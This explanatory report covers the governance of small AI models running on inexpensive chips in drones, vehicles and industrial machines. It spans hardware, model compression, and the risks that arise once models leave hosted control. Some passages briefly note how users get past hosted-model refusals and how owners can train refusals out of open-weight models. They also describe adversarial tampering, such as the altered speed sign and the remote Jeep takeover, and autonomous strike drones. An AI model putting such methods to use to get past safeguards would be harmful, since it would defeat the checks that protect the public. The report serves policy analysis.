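# Governing small AI models that run on cheap chips in drones, vehicles and industrial machines

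## On-device AI, mature-node chips and who operates them

On-device AI, also known as edge AI or onboard AI, runs on a computer inside the machine it serves. A chatbot, by contrast, sends the user's text to a data centre, where a large model computes the reply that is sent back. A delivery drone, a car that keeps itself in lane or a camera that looks for cracked bottles on a production line often cannot depend on that round trip, so it carries its own small model and chip. Governments' main controls on advanced AI target very powerful chips and very large training runs, so they mostly do not apply to the weaker chips and smaller models in these machines. Alternative controls would depend on how the machines work, which chips they contain and who runs them.

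In *Onboard AI*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Miller and Lohn (2023) give several reasons for running a model on the machine itself. A car that waited for a distant server would react late to changes on the road. A surgical robot that lost its connection could endanger the patient. Apple runs face recognition on the iPhone because of its privacy policy. On a battlefield, an enemy can jam the link, destroy the mobile data centre it connects to, or trace the transmission back to a soldier. But chips for onboard use perform orders of magnitude fewer calculations than data-centre chips, and a more powerful chip needs a heavier battery, which a small drone cannot lift.

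### One camera frame, from lens to motor

Suppose a small drone is following a van. The image sensor in the drone's camera turns light into a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A processor then shrinks the picture to the model's input size. At 640 by 640 pixels, the picture contains 1,228,800 numbers.

The model is a long, fixed series of calculations, mostly multiplications and additions, that turns those numbers into an answer. The constants in these calculations are called parameters. In training, a computer sets the parameters by running the model on many thousands of labelled pictures and adjusting them a little each time, until the answers come close to the labels. This usually happens in a data centre, before the model goes onto the drone. The drone performs only inference, which means running the trained model on a new picture, and the parameters normally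 stay the same during flight.

A detection model outputs a list of objects, each with a box marking its place in the image, a label such as "van" and a confidence score. A tracking program matches the boxes in each frame with those in the previous one, so that the drone keeps following the same van when another passes. If the van's box has drifted to the right of the image, the program computes a right turn and sends it to the flight controller. This is a separate and much simpler computer that reads the gyroscopes hundreds of times a second and keeps the aircraft stable. The flight controller works out how fast each propeller must spin to make the turn, and the motor drivers supply the current. The next frame arrives perhaps a thirtieth of a second after the first. In this design the model never drives a motor directly, and an engineer can insert a check between the model's output and the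 flight controller.

The amount of calculation required depends mostly on the detector. Miller and Lohn compared the largest and smallest members of YOLOv7, a family of open-source detection models. The smallest was one twenty-fifth the size and needed one sixtieth of the calculations, few enough for a low-power chip on a small drone. It scored 38.7% in mean average precision, a measure of how well a detector finds the right objects and draws accurate boxes around them. The largest scored about 57%. The small version needs roughly 14 billion operations per picture, or about 0.4 trillion a second at 30 pictures a second.

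Those scores are three years old. At the time, the best detector of any size scored only about 65%, and Miller and Lohn judged open-source detectors too unreliable for automatic targeting.

### Cheap chips and old chips

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing technology, called a process node, in nanometres. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026) describes a node as the set of design rules and manufacturing techniques behind a chip. A smaller number generally means newer technology, but for some kinds of chip the node does not indicate performance.

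The table lists some of the chips and boards builders use in drones, vehicles and industrial machines. The rates are peak figures in trillions of operations per second (TOPS) for 8-bit numbers, unless the table gives another format.

| Chip or board | Typical use | Process node | Peak rate (TOPS) | Power | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Movidius Myriad 2 | Camera drones, smart cameras | 28 nm | About 0.1 (16-bit) | About 1 W | $79 as a USB stick (2017) |
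| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-8L accelerator | Hobby robots, light industrial control | 16 nm (main processor) | 13 | 27 W supply for the whole board | $70 for the accelerator kit (2024) |
| Rockchip RK3588 | Single-board computers, industrial controllers | 8 nm | 6 | Varies by board | Varies by board |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano Super | Delivery drones, small robots | 8 nm | 67 | 7–25 W | $399 for the developer kit (2026) |
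| Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin 64GB | Larger robots, industrial machines | 8 nm | 275 | 15–60 W | $2,999 for the module, in bulk (2026) |
| Nvidia Drive Orin | Cars | 8 nm | 254 | 50–60 W with air cooling | No list price |

The first three rows give the makers' launch figures. For Orin, the node ("Samsung 8nm") and the car version's figures come from Nvidia's own slides, *NVIDIA Orin System-on-Chip* (Ditty, 2022). The small kit's figures come from the shop listing for NVIDIA's *Jetson Orin Nano Super Developer Kit*, and the larger module's price comes from JetsonHacks (2026), a newsletter for people who build with these boards. Prices change a lot. The small kit cost $499 in 2023, $249 from December 2024 and $399 after Nvidia raised prices across almost the whole range in 2026.

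Nvidia's peak rates also overstate the chips' speed because they assume sparsity, a technique in which half of the model's parameters are zero in a regular pattern and the chip skips them. JetsonHacks (2022) lists the AGX Orin at 275 TOPS with sparsity and 138 without it, and the same halving takes the Orin Nano Super from 67 to about 33. Even at that rate, the Orin Nano Super has, in theory, about eighty times the computing speed that the small YOLOv7 detector needs at 30 pictures a second. The Myriad 2 would run the same detector at about seven pictures a second at best.

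Orin is cheap and outside the export controls, but it is neither old nor a mature-node chip by the official US test. The federal regulation, in eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor*, counts a logic chip as legacy if it belongs to the 28-nanometre generation or an older one. It excludes chips with fin-shaped transistors, which manufacturers adopted for newer generations, and chips with advanced three-dimensional packaging. Memory chips have separate limits. The regulation implements the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which bars companies that accept its subsidies from making chips below 28 nanometres in China for ten years.

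Usage outside that law is looser. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, treats "legacy" and "mature-node" as the same thing in its *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*. According to the Congressional Research Service, people often draw the line at either 22 or 28 nanometres, while Chinese policy counts 28-nanometre technology as advanced. Orin doesn't count as mature-node under any of these definitions. Neither does the older and weaker Jetson Nano, which Nvidia once listed at $99 in bulk. JetsonHacks (2021) lists the Nano's chip at 20 nanometres and the chip in the generation between Nano and Orin at 12.

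A chip's node describes how a factory made it. US export rules for AI chips depend chiefly on how fast a chip calculates, and a chip made with a fairly new process can still be slow by data-centre standards. A "below-threshold" chip is too weak to fall under those rules, whatever its node. The Myriad 2 is both mature-node and below-threshold, while the Orin chips in the table are only below-threshold. NVIDIA's *Jetson FAQ* assigns the company's Jetson modules and kits to category 5A992.C, a class for mass-market goods with encryption, and NVIDIA has listed China among the places where it sells Orin modules. A restriction on mature-node chips would miss the AI computer in a delivery drone but cover a great many harmless parts in ordinary cars.

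### Who makes the mature-node chips

Mature nodes matter to these machines because the AI processor is only one of many chips on board. Mature-node chips are typically used for communications, power electronics and sensing, and a drone needs all three. The Congressional Research Service reports that mature nodes accounted for 88% of the chips sold worldwide in 2023 by number and 40% by value. The average car in the Bureau of Industry and Security's survey contained more than 1,700 chips. Many of the most advanced American weapons also depend on mature-node chips, according to the Hoover Institution, which Stewart (2025) cited in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

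China's share of the world's mature-node chipmaking in the middle of the decade can fairly be put at about a third, though estimates vary with what the analyst counts. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the US industry's trade group, put China's share of capacity at 19% in 2015 and 33% in 2023. The Congressional Research Service quotes figures from the research firm TrendForce that put China's share of actual production at 34% in 2024, and the Service thinks it could pass 38% by 2030. Tom's Hardware reported a rise from 28% in 2025 to 39% by 2027.

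It is clearer that China's share of mature-node capacity is growing than how large that share is. According to the trade group, China accounted for 72% of the world's growth in mature-node capacity between 2015 and 2023. Its capacity grew by 12.1% a year while world demand for such chips grew by 2.9%. I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, reported that TrendForce found Chinese manufacturers account for nearly 70% of the current expansion on 12-inch wafers, the larger and more efficient size.

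China's share of the chips in finished products can be much smaller than its third of the world's capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed 97 companies that build chips into their goods, with nearly $3 trillion in combined annual revenue, and estimated that Chinese-owned contract factories had made only 2.8% of the chips in those goods. Yet products accounting for two-thirds of the companies' sales contained, or probably contained, at least one of these chips, and 44% of the companies could not tell whether their products contained any. Chips are hard to trace because the firm that designs a chip often pays another to make it, distributors stand between maker and buyer, and the chip itself frequently shows no physical sign of where it came from. An official trying to find out how a chip reached an anonymous drone is in a worse position than these companies, which were tracing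 parts in their own products.

### What the models do today

Even the weakest chip in the table, the Myriad 2, can do useful work. DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, put it in the Phantom 4 in 2016 to help the aircraft sense obstacles and follow a person. A drone can also navigate without satellite signals on fairly modest hardware. It compares successive pictures of the ground to estimate how far it has moved, then corrects the estimate against a stored map. Much of this is ordinary geometry, and a small model recognises landmarks where the geometry alone is unreliable.

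Wing, the drone-delivery company owned by Alphabet, flies its fleet with NVIDIA's Orin Nano Super board. Ryan (2026) reports in *Wing To Evaluate New Nvidia AI For Delivery Drones* that the aircraft check the delivery area for obstacles on their own and can shift position before lowering an order. NVIDIA states that the same board can run language models and vision-language models of up to 8 billion parameters, over a thousand times the size of the small YOLOv7 detector. In factories, the usual task is inspection, in which a model compares camera images of each item with what it has learned a good one looks like.

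Cars need more computing because they have several cameras and must react at motorway speed. A driver-assistance system finds lanes, vehicles and pedestrians, predicts where they will go, and steers or brakes accordingly. Ditty's slides show up to four Orin chips working together to do this. They also show a "safety island" inside each chip, a section with its own power and connections. Its processor cores run in lockstep, meaning that two cores carry out the same instructions so that the hardware can catch a fault when their results differ. This can catch a failing circuit but not a model that misclassifies a pedestrian as a shadow, because both cores would produce the same wrong result.

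At the top of the range, NVIDIA sells the Jetson Thor kit for humanoid robots and fleets of machines. At $5,499, the kit is not cheap. Its peak rate is 2,070 trillion operations a second, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity, so it is not directly comparable with those in the table.

Peak rates are only a rough guide to what a device can do. NVIDIA (2026) has announced a successor to the Orin Nano Super, due in the first half of 2027, that raises the peak rate by 16%, from 67 to 78 TOPS. The company promises twice the inference speed, partly because the new board moves data to and from memory faster. Software can also speed up boards already in use. Owners of the original Orin Nano kit could install an update that unlocked the higher power setting "Super" refers to, and JetsonHacks (2024) puts the gain at 30 to 70%. A regulator who sorted these boards by the peak rate published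 when they were sold would have missed most of the improvement in both cases.

### Cooperative and non-cooperative operators

A cooperative operator is a maker or user whom the authorities can identify and who has legal or commercial reasons to follow the rules. Wing, for example, needs permission from aviation regulators to fly, its parent company has assets to lose, and its customers would leave after a bad accident. A carmaker is in much the same position, and so is a factory that has to satisfy its insurer. A non-cooperative operator is one whom the authorities cannot identify or who has no such reasons. Examples are a smuggler, an armed group, or an army whose government rejects the rule in question. Both kinds can use the same hardware, and investigators have repeatedly found ordinary commercial chips in the wreckage of weapons.

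Their needs as customers differ, though, as Nvidia's terms of sale show. The company sells developer kits for experiments and production modules for finished goods. A module comes with a stated working life of five or ten years, a three-year warranty, long-term guaranteed supply and formal notice of any change to its parts. A firm that plans to sell thousands of robots and repair them for years needs those assurances, and relying on them ties it to its supplier. A kit has a one-year warranty and no stated working life, and Nvidia says customers should not build it into products. Someone who wants a few dozen drones for a single flight each can ignore that advice and order the kits from Amazon or another retailer.

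Companies cannot always be sorted into cooperative and non-cooperative, because the same carmaker may follow safety law closely in one country and resist a disclosure rule in another. Machines can also change hands. A cooperative manufacturer can sell to a buyer who resells the machine, and a thief can steal a drone from a well-run company. Cooperation at one point in the supply chain also gives little control over the next. Jetson modules ship with no software installed, according to NVIDIA, and the customer loads the system and model it has prepared. A chip supplier that complies with every rule may therefore not know which model its chip will run.

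## How capable models are made small enough for a device

A customer who buys a bare Jetson module must find a model that fits it, and many useful models start out too large. The Orin Nano Super has 8 gigabytes (GB) of memory, shared between its main processor and graphics processor. A language model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB in the 16-bit format developers commonly use. Engineers shrink models by distillation, pruning and quantization, often using more than one of these on the same model.

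### Distillation

Distillation trains a small model (the student) to imitate the outputs of a large one (the teacher). An engineer runs the teacher on many inputs, records its outputs, and adjusts the student's parameters until its outputs on the same inputs are close to the teacher's. The teacher's outputs contain more information than ordinary labels. If a person labels a picture "van", the teacher might give van 70%, truck 25% and car 5%, so the student's training also reflects how much this van resembles a truck.

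A common measure of the mismatch between teacher and student is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all the labels, where p is the teacher's probability for a label and q is the student's. If the teacher gives van 70%, truck 25% and car 5%, and the student gives van 50%, truck 25% and car 25%, the divergence is 0.7 ln(1.4) + 0.25 ln(1) + 0.05 ln(0.2), or about 0.16. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, and training reduces it across the whole set of inputs.

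With language models, engineers often have only the text the teacher generates, so they train the student on that. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by training a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family on text generated by its own much larger model, R1.

A student has fewer parameters than its teacher, and it tends to do badly on anything its training inputs did not cover. Other kinds of narrow training have the same effect. In *LiteVLA-H*, Williams, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 256-million-parameter model to guide a drone. When they used only flight data, its action success was 84.2%, but its score for captioning ordinary pictures was 0.31. They then mixed in aerial scenes and general captions, and added a distillation term with an earlier version of the model as the teacher. The caption score rose to 0.82, while action success fell by 1.1 percentage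 points. A small model can therefore keep some general ability if its developers train for it.

### Pruning

Pruning removes the parameters that contribute least. An engineer ranks the parameters, often by absolute value, sets the lowest-ranked to zero and trains the rest a little longer to recover lost accuracy. The engineer can repeat this until accuracy drops too far.

Setting scattered parameters to zero saves little by itself, because an ordinary chip stores a zero and multiplies by it like any other number. Nvidia's Orin chips skip zeros only when they fall in the regular pattern that the company's peak rates assume. Removing whole rows or layers leaves a smaller model that any chip can run faster, but it usually reduces accuracy more, because useful parameters are removed along with useless ones. Accuracy on rare cases is especially at risk, because a parameter that matters for only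 a few training pictures looks unimportant on average.

Some cuts can be easy when a robot has a narrow job. *ASENA* (2026) describes a navigation model for a humanoid robot with a Jetson AGX Thor computer. Its developers shortened the vocabulary the model uses for its output, and the time it took to write out a route fell from 847 to 694 milliseconds.

### Quantization

Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Inference Optimisations Survive the Closed Loop?*, set out one version of the method. They split the parameters into groups of 128 and find the largest absolute value in each group. They divide that value by the largest whole number the format allows, which is 127 for 8 bits and 7 for 4 bits, to get the group's scale. Then they divide every parameter w in the group by the scale and round the result.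 For b bits:

scale = max|w| ÷ (2^(b−1) − 1)

stored number = round(w ÷ scale)

During inference the software multiplies each stored number by its scale to get back an approximation of the original.

Suppose the largest value in a group is 0.35. At 4 bits the scale is 0.05, so a parameter of 0.12 becomes 2.4, rounds to 2 and is restored as 0.10. At 8 bits the same parameter is restored as 0.121. One unusually large parameter can make the rest of its group much less accurate. If the largest value were 1.4, the 4-bit scale would be 0.2, and every parameter between -0.1 and 0.1 would become zero.

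Reducing a model's parameters to 8 bits usually has little effect on its performance, but reducing them to 4 bits can make it noticeably worse. *vla.cpp* (2026) reports that a robot model completed 196 of 200 simulated tasks with 16-bit parameters, 197 with 8-bit and 190 with 4-bit. Chance could explain differences that small, but the error in the model's movement commands was about eleven times larger at 4 bits than at 8.

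A model can also behave differently after it is compressed or moved to different hardware, even if its success rate stays similar. An 8-bit version of the *ASENA* robot's model chose the same full route as the original on only 83% of 256 test inputs. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) found that the same model file gave some different answers when run on a drone's computer instead of a Mac.

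### The arithmetic of memory and speed

The memory a model needs follows from its number of parameters and the bits that each one takes:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits ÷ 8

A model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 GB at 16 bits, 8 GB at 8 bits and 4 GB at 4 bits. Only the 4-bit version fits on the Orin Nano Super, because the operating system and other programs need part of the board's 8 GB of memory. The 4-bit version actually needs slightly more than 4 GB, because the scales also take space. The research group Epoch AI allows 0.54 bytes per parameter for a typical 4-bit model, which makes 4.3 GB. A language model also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the text it has handled so far.

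An object detector needs far less memory. The small YOLOv7 model has about 6 million parameters, which take up 12 megabytes at 16 bits and 6 at 8 bits. Much of the world's machinery runs on even smaller computers called microcontrollers. Rüb and Gerhards (2026) report in *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded Agent Systems at the Edge* that a typical microcontroller has less than 512 kilobytes of fast memory. At 8 bits, that holds at most about half a million parameters. Such a chip can recognise a spoken keyword or an odd vibration in a motor, but it cannot run a useful language model.

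Speed depends on memory as well. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a short piece of text, often a whole word. For each token the chip has to read practically all of the model's parameters from memory. This gives a rough ceiling:

tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ model size

The Orin Nano Super can read 102 GB a second from memory, so a 4 GB model can produce at most about 25 tokens a second. NVIDIA measured 19 with Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). The chip's calculating speed hardly matters here, because each token takes about 16 billion operations, two per parameter, and the board can do 17 trillion 16-bit operations a second, enough for roughly a thousand tokens.

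The ceiling applies to a chip that answers one request at a time with a model that uses all of its parameters for every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which makes them faster, but the whole model still has to fit in memory. A detector uses each parameter many times on a single picture, so calculating speed usually matters more than memory bandwidth.

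Actual speed can fall well below the ceiling. NVIDIA reports 9 tokens a second for a 9-billion-parameter model on the same board with different software, although the formula would allow about 23 at 4 bits. Quantization can even slow a model down. Huang and colleagues quantized parts of SmolVLA, a robot model with 450 million parameters, and cut its storage by up to 35%. But none of the compressed versions ran faster than the original on an Orin Nano, and the most compressed one took an average of 1,013 milliseconds per run, up from 825. Their software converted the stored numbers back to 16 bits before every multiplication. Software that calculates directly with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers avoids this step, if the chip supports it.

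### Language models on single-board computers

*Cloud to Edge* (Renney, Trad and colleagues, 2026) timed language models on small boards that hobbyists and industrial firms buy. The models had 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and came from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek distilled families. The researchers quantized them to 4 bits, asked each to explain why the sky is blue, stopped it after 100 tokens and averaged five runs. The table gives the results for the three models that ran on every board, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

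| Board | Accelerator's peak rate (TOPS) | Tokens per second | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5Stack LLM module | 3.2 | 2–3 | About 1.4 W |
| Raspberry Pi 5, main processor only | None | Under 0.4 | 11 W |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H accelerator | 40 (4-bit) | 2–6 | 6 W |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super, main processor only | Not in use | 4–7 | 12–13 W |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super, graphics processor | 67 (with sparsity) | 9–10 | 12–13 W |

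Accelerators mattered most where the main processor was weak. On the Raspberry Pi, the Hailo chip cut energy per token by a factor of 10 to 40. Peak rate was again a poor predictor of actual speed. The M5Stack module has less than a tenth of the Hailo chip's peak rate, but it was about as fast on some models, and it drew a quarter as much power.

The Jetson results look low compared with NVIDIA's own result of 43 tokens a second on the same board for Llama 3.2 3B, a model at least twice the size. The two tests used different software, and Renney and colleagues also included the wait for the first token in their timing. Carefully tuned software might run a model several times faster than a standard package.

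A model that generates 10 tokens a second takes two seconds to produce a 20-token sentence. In that time, a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 30 metres. Such a model could interpret an order or summarise a flight, but it would be too slow to steer around a branch. The benchmark measured only speed and energy, not how often the answers were right.

### Models that turn images and instructions into movement

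Since a robot does not need sentences to move, developers have built vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movement commands. Williams and colleagues trained one for drones. On a Jetson AGX Orin, it produces a guidance command for the flight controller in 51 milliseconds, or about 20 a second. When it describes the scene in words instead, it produces six or seven descriptions a second. Williams and colleagues caution that these timings alone do not prove that the model can fly well.

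Many larger models are too slow. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 open models, one of them in two versions, on Nvidia's top board, the Jetson AGX Thor. A run took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds. Only ten of the 19 configurations could keep up with a simulated robot that makes 20 movements a second. The models were tested as released, without optional speed-ups. Lower precision and better software made one of them, π0.5, more than seven times as fast on the same board.

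Some models keep up with the robot only because they plan far ahead. A model that produces 50 movements per run has two and a half seconds to prepare the next 50, but the robot acts on an old image during that time. Huang and colleagues tested the effect in simulation, with SmolVLA running on a PC. The model succeeded in 76% of attempts when it got a new image after every 20 movements, and in 56% when it got one only after every 50. Old images would probably cause more failures for a drone in traffic than for a robot arm at a table, because the drone's surroundings change faster.

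A model's size is a poor guide to its speed when designs differ. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the number of parameters explained only 9% of the variation in running time on the Jetson. VLA-0 was 53 times slower than GR00T N1.7, which is nearly as large, because VLA-0 outputs its movements as 208 separate tokens. Among models of the same design, size has a large effect on speed. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) uses a mathematical model of the hardware to estimate that a version of a robot model with 2.7 billion parameters would run 19 times a second on a Jetson Thor, while a version with 16.7 billion would run only about twice a second.

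### How far small models trail the frontier

*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a November 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that general-purpose AI still lacks the ability and speed to match human drone operators. Small, narrow models respond quickly but cannot handle many complex battlefield decisions. Large models can make these decisions, but they are too slow for many drone tasks and have not yet proved reliable in changing conditions. *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the large image-and-text models it tested on drone missions. Such models typically depend on cloud computing.

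A narrow model can still be dangerous. Scaleout, a Swedish startup, has tested a drone that uses YOLO-family detectors running on an Orin Nano to find and intercept military vehicles. Downing (2026) reported in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* that the drone picks and bombs its targets without human input or outside communications. GovAI expects militaries to field autonomous systems even if those systems perform worse than human operators, especially for lower-risk tasks.

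GovAI forecasts that, if current hardware limits and efficiency trends hold, models as capable as today's frontier models will not fit on most drones for at least one to three years. The earliest date would be late 2027. The forecast covers only whether such a model would fit on a drone. Using it well would also require faster responses and better performance on drone tasks. GovAI expects the most sophisticated autonomy to appear first on small numbers of large, expensive aircraft and on drones that rely on computers elsewhere.

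Small models have improved quickly on other hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a single gaming graphics card matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 and has 32 GB of memory, enough for about 40 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each.

But a gaming card is poorly suited to a drone, because it needs a PC around it, strong cooling and a great deal of power. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at 575 watts, so half an hour at full load takes about 290 watt-hours. Renney and colleagues cite a range of 90 to 260 watt-hours per kilogram for drone batteries, so the card alone would need 1.1 to 3.2 kilograms of battery. The Orin Nano Super, at its full 25 watts, would need 50 to 140 grams for the same half hour. A Jetson Thor could run the same 40-billion-parameter model within 130 watts, but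 its memory bandwidth of 273 GB a second would limit the model to about 14 tokens a second. Its price and weight also suit the large aircraft in GovAI's forecast better than a cheap drone.

The builder of a device with no data link also needs the model's parameters, and the companies with the best models mostly keep theirs private. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, gives longer gaps for some skills, with six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, which is closer to what a robot has to do. Many of these open models are also far too large for a small machine. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, would need about 118 GB at 4 bits per parameter, nearly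 fifteen times the memory of an Orin Nano Super.

Equal benchmark scores may also overstate what a small model can do. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. Its own figures are consistent with this. Models that fit on a gaming card trailed by about seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, but by more than twelve months when people chose which answer they preferred.

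An 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled in May 2025 scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading hosted model from Anthropic, had scored 60% seven months earlier. Stored at 4 bits each, the DeepSeek model's parameters would fit on an Orin Nano Super. However, the model reasons at length before it answers, and Epoch AI notes that such models can average 20,000 tokens per answer. At the 19 tokens a second that NVIDIA measured for a model of this size, an answer of that length would take over 17 minutes.

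## How the risk changes when the model runs inside the machine

Once someone has copied a DeepSeek model's parameters onto an Orin Nano Super, the model runs without DeepSeek's involvement, though it may need 17 minutes for an answer. The company receives no requests from the board and cannot find out who is using the model or for what, and it cannot stop them.

### Control over a hosted model and over a copy

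When a company hosts a model, every request passes through its computers, so its software can check each request before the model processes it and each answer before the user gets it. Developers also train the model to decline some requests. People still get past these controls by finding wordings that work and by opening new accounts under false names, but a host that discovers such a trick can block it for all its users at once.

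On a device, a model runs without the host's filters, with only the refusals, if any, trained into its parameters. The owner of an open-weight model can weaken those refusals with further training, without anyone's permission. Most models in drones have no refusals at all. An object detector receives only images, with no information about the drone's purpose, so it draws the same box around a van whether the drone is delivering a parcel or a bomb.

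A host can also log requests and look for suspicious patterns across many accounts. A device may keep a log too, but the owner has it, so even an identifiable maker with ordinary customers may not see it. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, reports in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) that Ford's Mustang Mach-E can send driving data to the company only with the owner's consent. The board found that the data Ford received did not include direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off, and that manufacturers can be slow to learn of crashes involving their driving systems.

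A company that hosts a model can easily suspend a user by closing the account, so that the next request fails. Ford has a weaker version of this control. The hands-free mode of its BlueCruise driving system requires a subscription, but without one the car can still steer and keep its distance while the driver's hands are on the wheel. The publisher of a downloaded model has no subscription to cancel. Its licence may forbid use in weapons, but a breach only gives the publisher grounds to sue, which is of little use against an army.

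Replacing a faulty model is also harder. A host changes the model on its own servers, and everyone gets the new one with their next request. A device maker has to update each machine, and a machine that never connects will keep the old model for as long as it runs. The NTSB asked Ford to improve BlueCruise and its driver monitoring in new vehicles, but those improvements would not change the cars already on the road.

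A model that runs on the device can still be connected to a network. A designer can even make the machine depend on that connection. Driverless haul trucks at some Australian mines, for example, stop when they lose the wireless network. Russian engineers, by contrast, removed the modem from an attack drone called the V2U. Whoever builds or owns the machine decides whether it has a link through which anyone else could control it.

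### What limits the harm

Small models are narrow, which rules out some of the worst harms. A detector that recognises vehicles cannot write malware or help someone make a poison. The machine's physical capacity also limits the harm it can do. The V2U carries up to 3.5 kilograms and flies for up to an hour at 60 kilometres an hour, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, so it can do serious damage to a vehicle or a group of people but not to a whole district.

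Harm is usually limited to one machine. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) examined severe-injury reports that American employers filed between 2015 and 2022 and found 77 robot accidents with 93 injuries, or about 1.2 per accident. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of the accidents and mostly caused finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots were involved in the other 23 and mostly caused fractures to the legs and feet. Many of these robots probably followed fixed programs, so the figures are weak evidence about how reliable AI is, but they do show how few people are normally within a robot's reach.

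The limit is much weaker when many machines share the same software. A fault in one version of a driving system is present in every car that runs it, although it causes harm only under the conditions that trigger it. In war, an army with one working model can copy it onto every drone it builds at almost no cost. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, gives a figure of about 2,200 launches in September 2025 for one cheap Russian drone, the Molniya-2. At several kilograms of payload each, that is several tonnes in a month. Those drones had only simple vision software, but a better model would spread through the fleet in the same way.

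### Accidents with cars and haul trucks

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 74.7 miles an hour on a highway in San Antonio, Texas. The car ahead changed lanes abruptly to avoid a Honda stopped in the centre lane. The Mach-E hit the Honda from behind and killed its driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 72.4 miles an hour through a 45-mile-an-hour work zone in Philadelphia. It hit a stationary Hyundai and pushed it into a stationary Toyota, killing the drivers of both cars. In each case, the NTSB found no record of the Mach-E or its driver braking or steering before impact.

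Part of the explanation is that Ford deliberately designed its adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 miles an hour, it does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and Ford was worried that braking for no reason would endanger the traffic behind. The owner's manual did not mention the speed limit on this function.

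Automatic emergency braking is a separate system and has no such cut-off, but it acts only when the radar and camera together give high confidence of a hazard. Ford told the investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to react to a stationary car at night and at highway speed. The driver was therefore the remaining safeguard. A camera watched the driver's eyes and set off an alert after five continuous seconds of looking away, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer. The camera also could not tell whether the driver was looking at the road or at a phone held up in the same direction.

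The NTSB mainly blamed the drivers, both of whom it judged distracted and too reliant on the automation. The Philadelphia driver was also impaired by alcohol. It said the contributing causes included the car's failure to detect the Honda in San Antonio and Ford's system allowing excessive speed in Philadelphia. These crashes are a poor argument for host-style filters, because nobody made a request that a filter could have refused.

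The risk depended on how soon the maker learned of the weakness and how many cars it could then change. Incident reports and recalls address these two factors.

Stopping a machine when it loses its connection can create a new risk, because someone then has to approach it without being sure what it will do next. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes the failure of a trailer that provided wireless coverage for driverless haul trucks. Two trucks stopped, as their rules required. Two operators went out to recover them manually, and both trucks drove forward as the operators tried to board. The regulator classed this as a near miss.

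WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes another accident, in which a driverless truck was following its instructions. A control room operator sent the truck through a right turn at night, at an intersection that existed in the control system but that nobody had marked on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart did not know the truck's path, and the two vehicles collided.

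### Tampering with a legitimate device

An attacker who tampers with a machine can use it against an owner who has done nothing wrong. In 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while Andy Greenberg, a Wired reporter who had agreed to the test, drove it on a highway. The accelerator stopped working, and the Jeep slowed to a crawl with traffic coming up behind. Fiat Chrysler, its maker, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to fix the software.

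The case also applies to machines that run an AI model, although the researchers did not attack one. They got in through a data connection, the kind makers use to collect logs and send updates. Removing it would protect the machine from remote attack but leave the maker unable to repair it. Many vehicles had the same weakness, so a malicious attacker could have targeted more than one.

An attacker can also mislead a model without touching the device. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee made a small change to a 35-mile-an-hour speed sign. The camera system in two older Teslas read it as 85, and the cars began to speed up.

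### Hostile use and the V2U drone

In hostile use, the operator intends the harm, and the machine may be working as designed. The V2U, a Russian drone, is the best-documented early example. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, reported that Russian forces were using it on the Sumy front in north-eastern Ukraine. Ukrainian military intelligence took one apart and found a Jetson Orin module in a Chinese minicomputer. The drone had only one satellite-navigation receiver, so the analysts inferred that it navigated mainly by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain.

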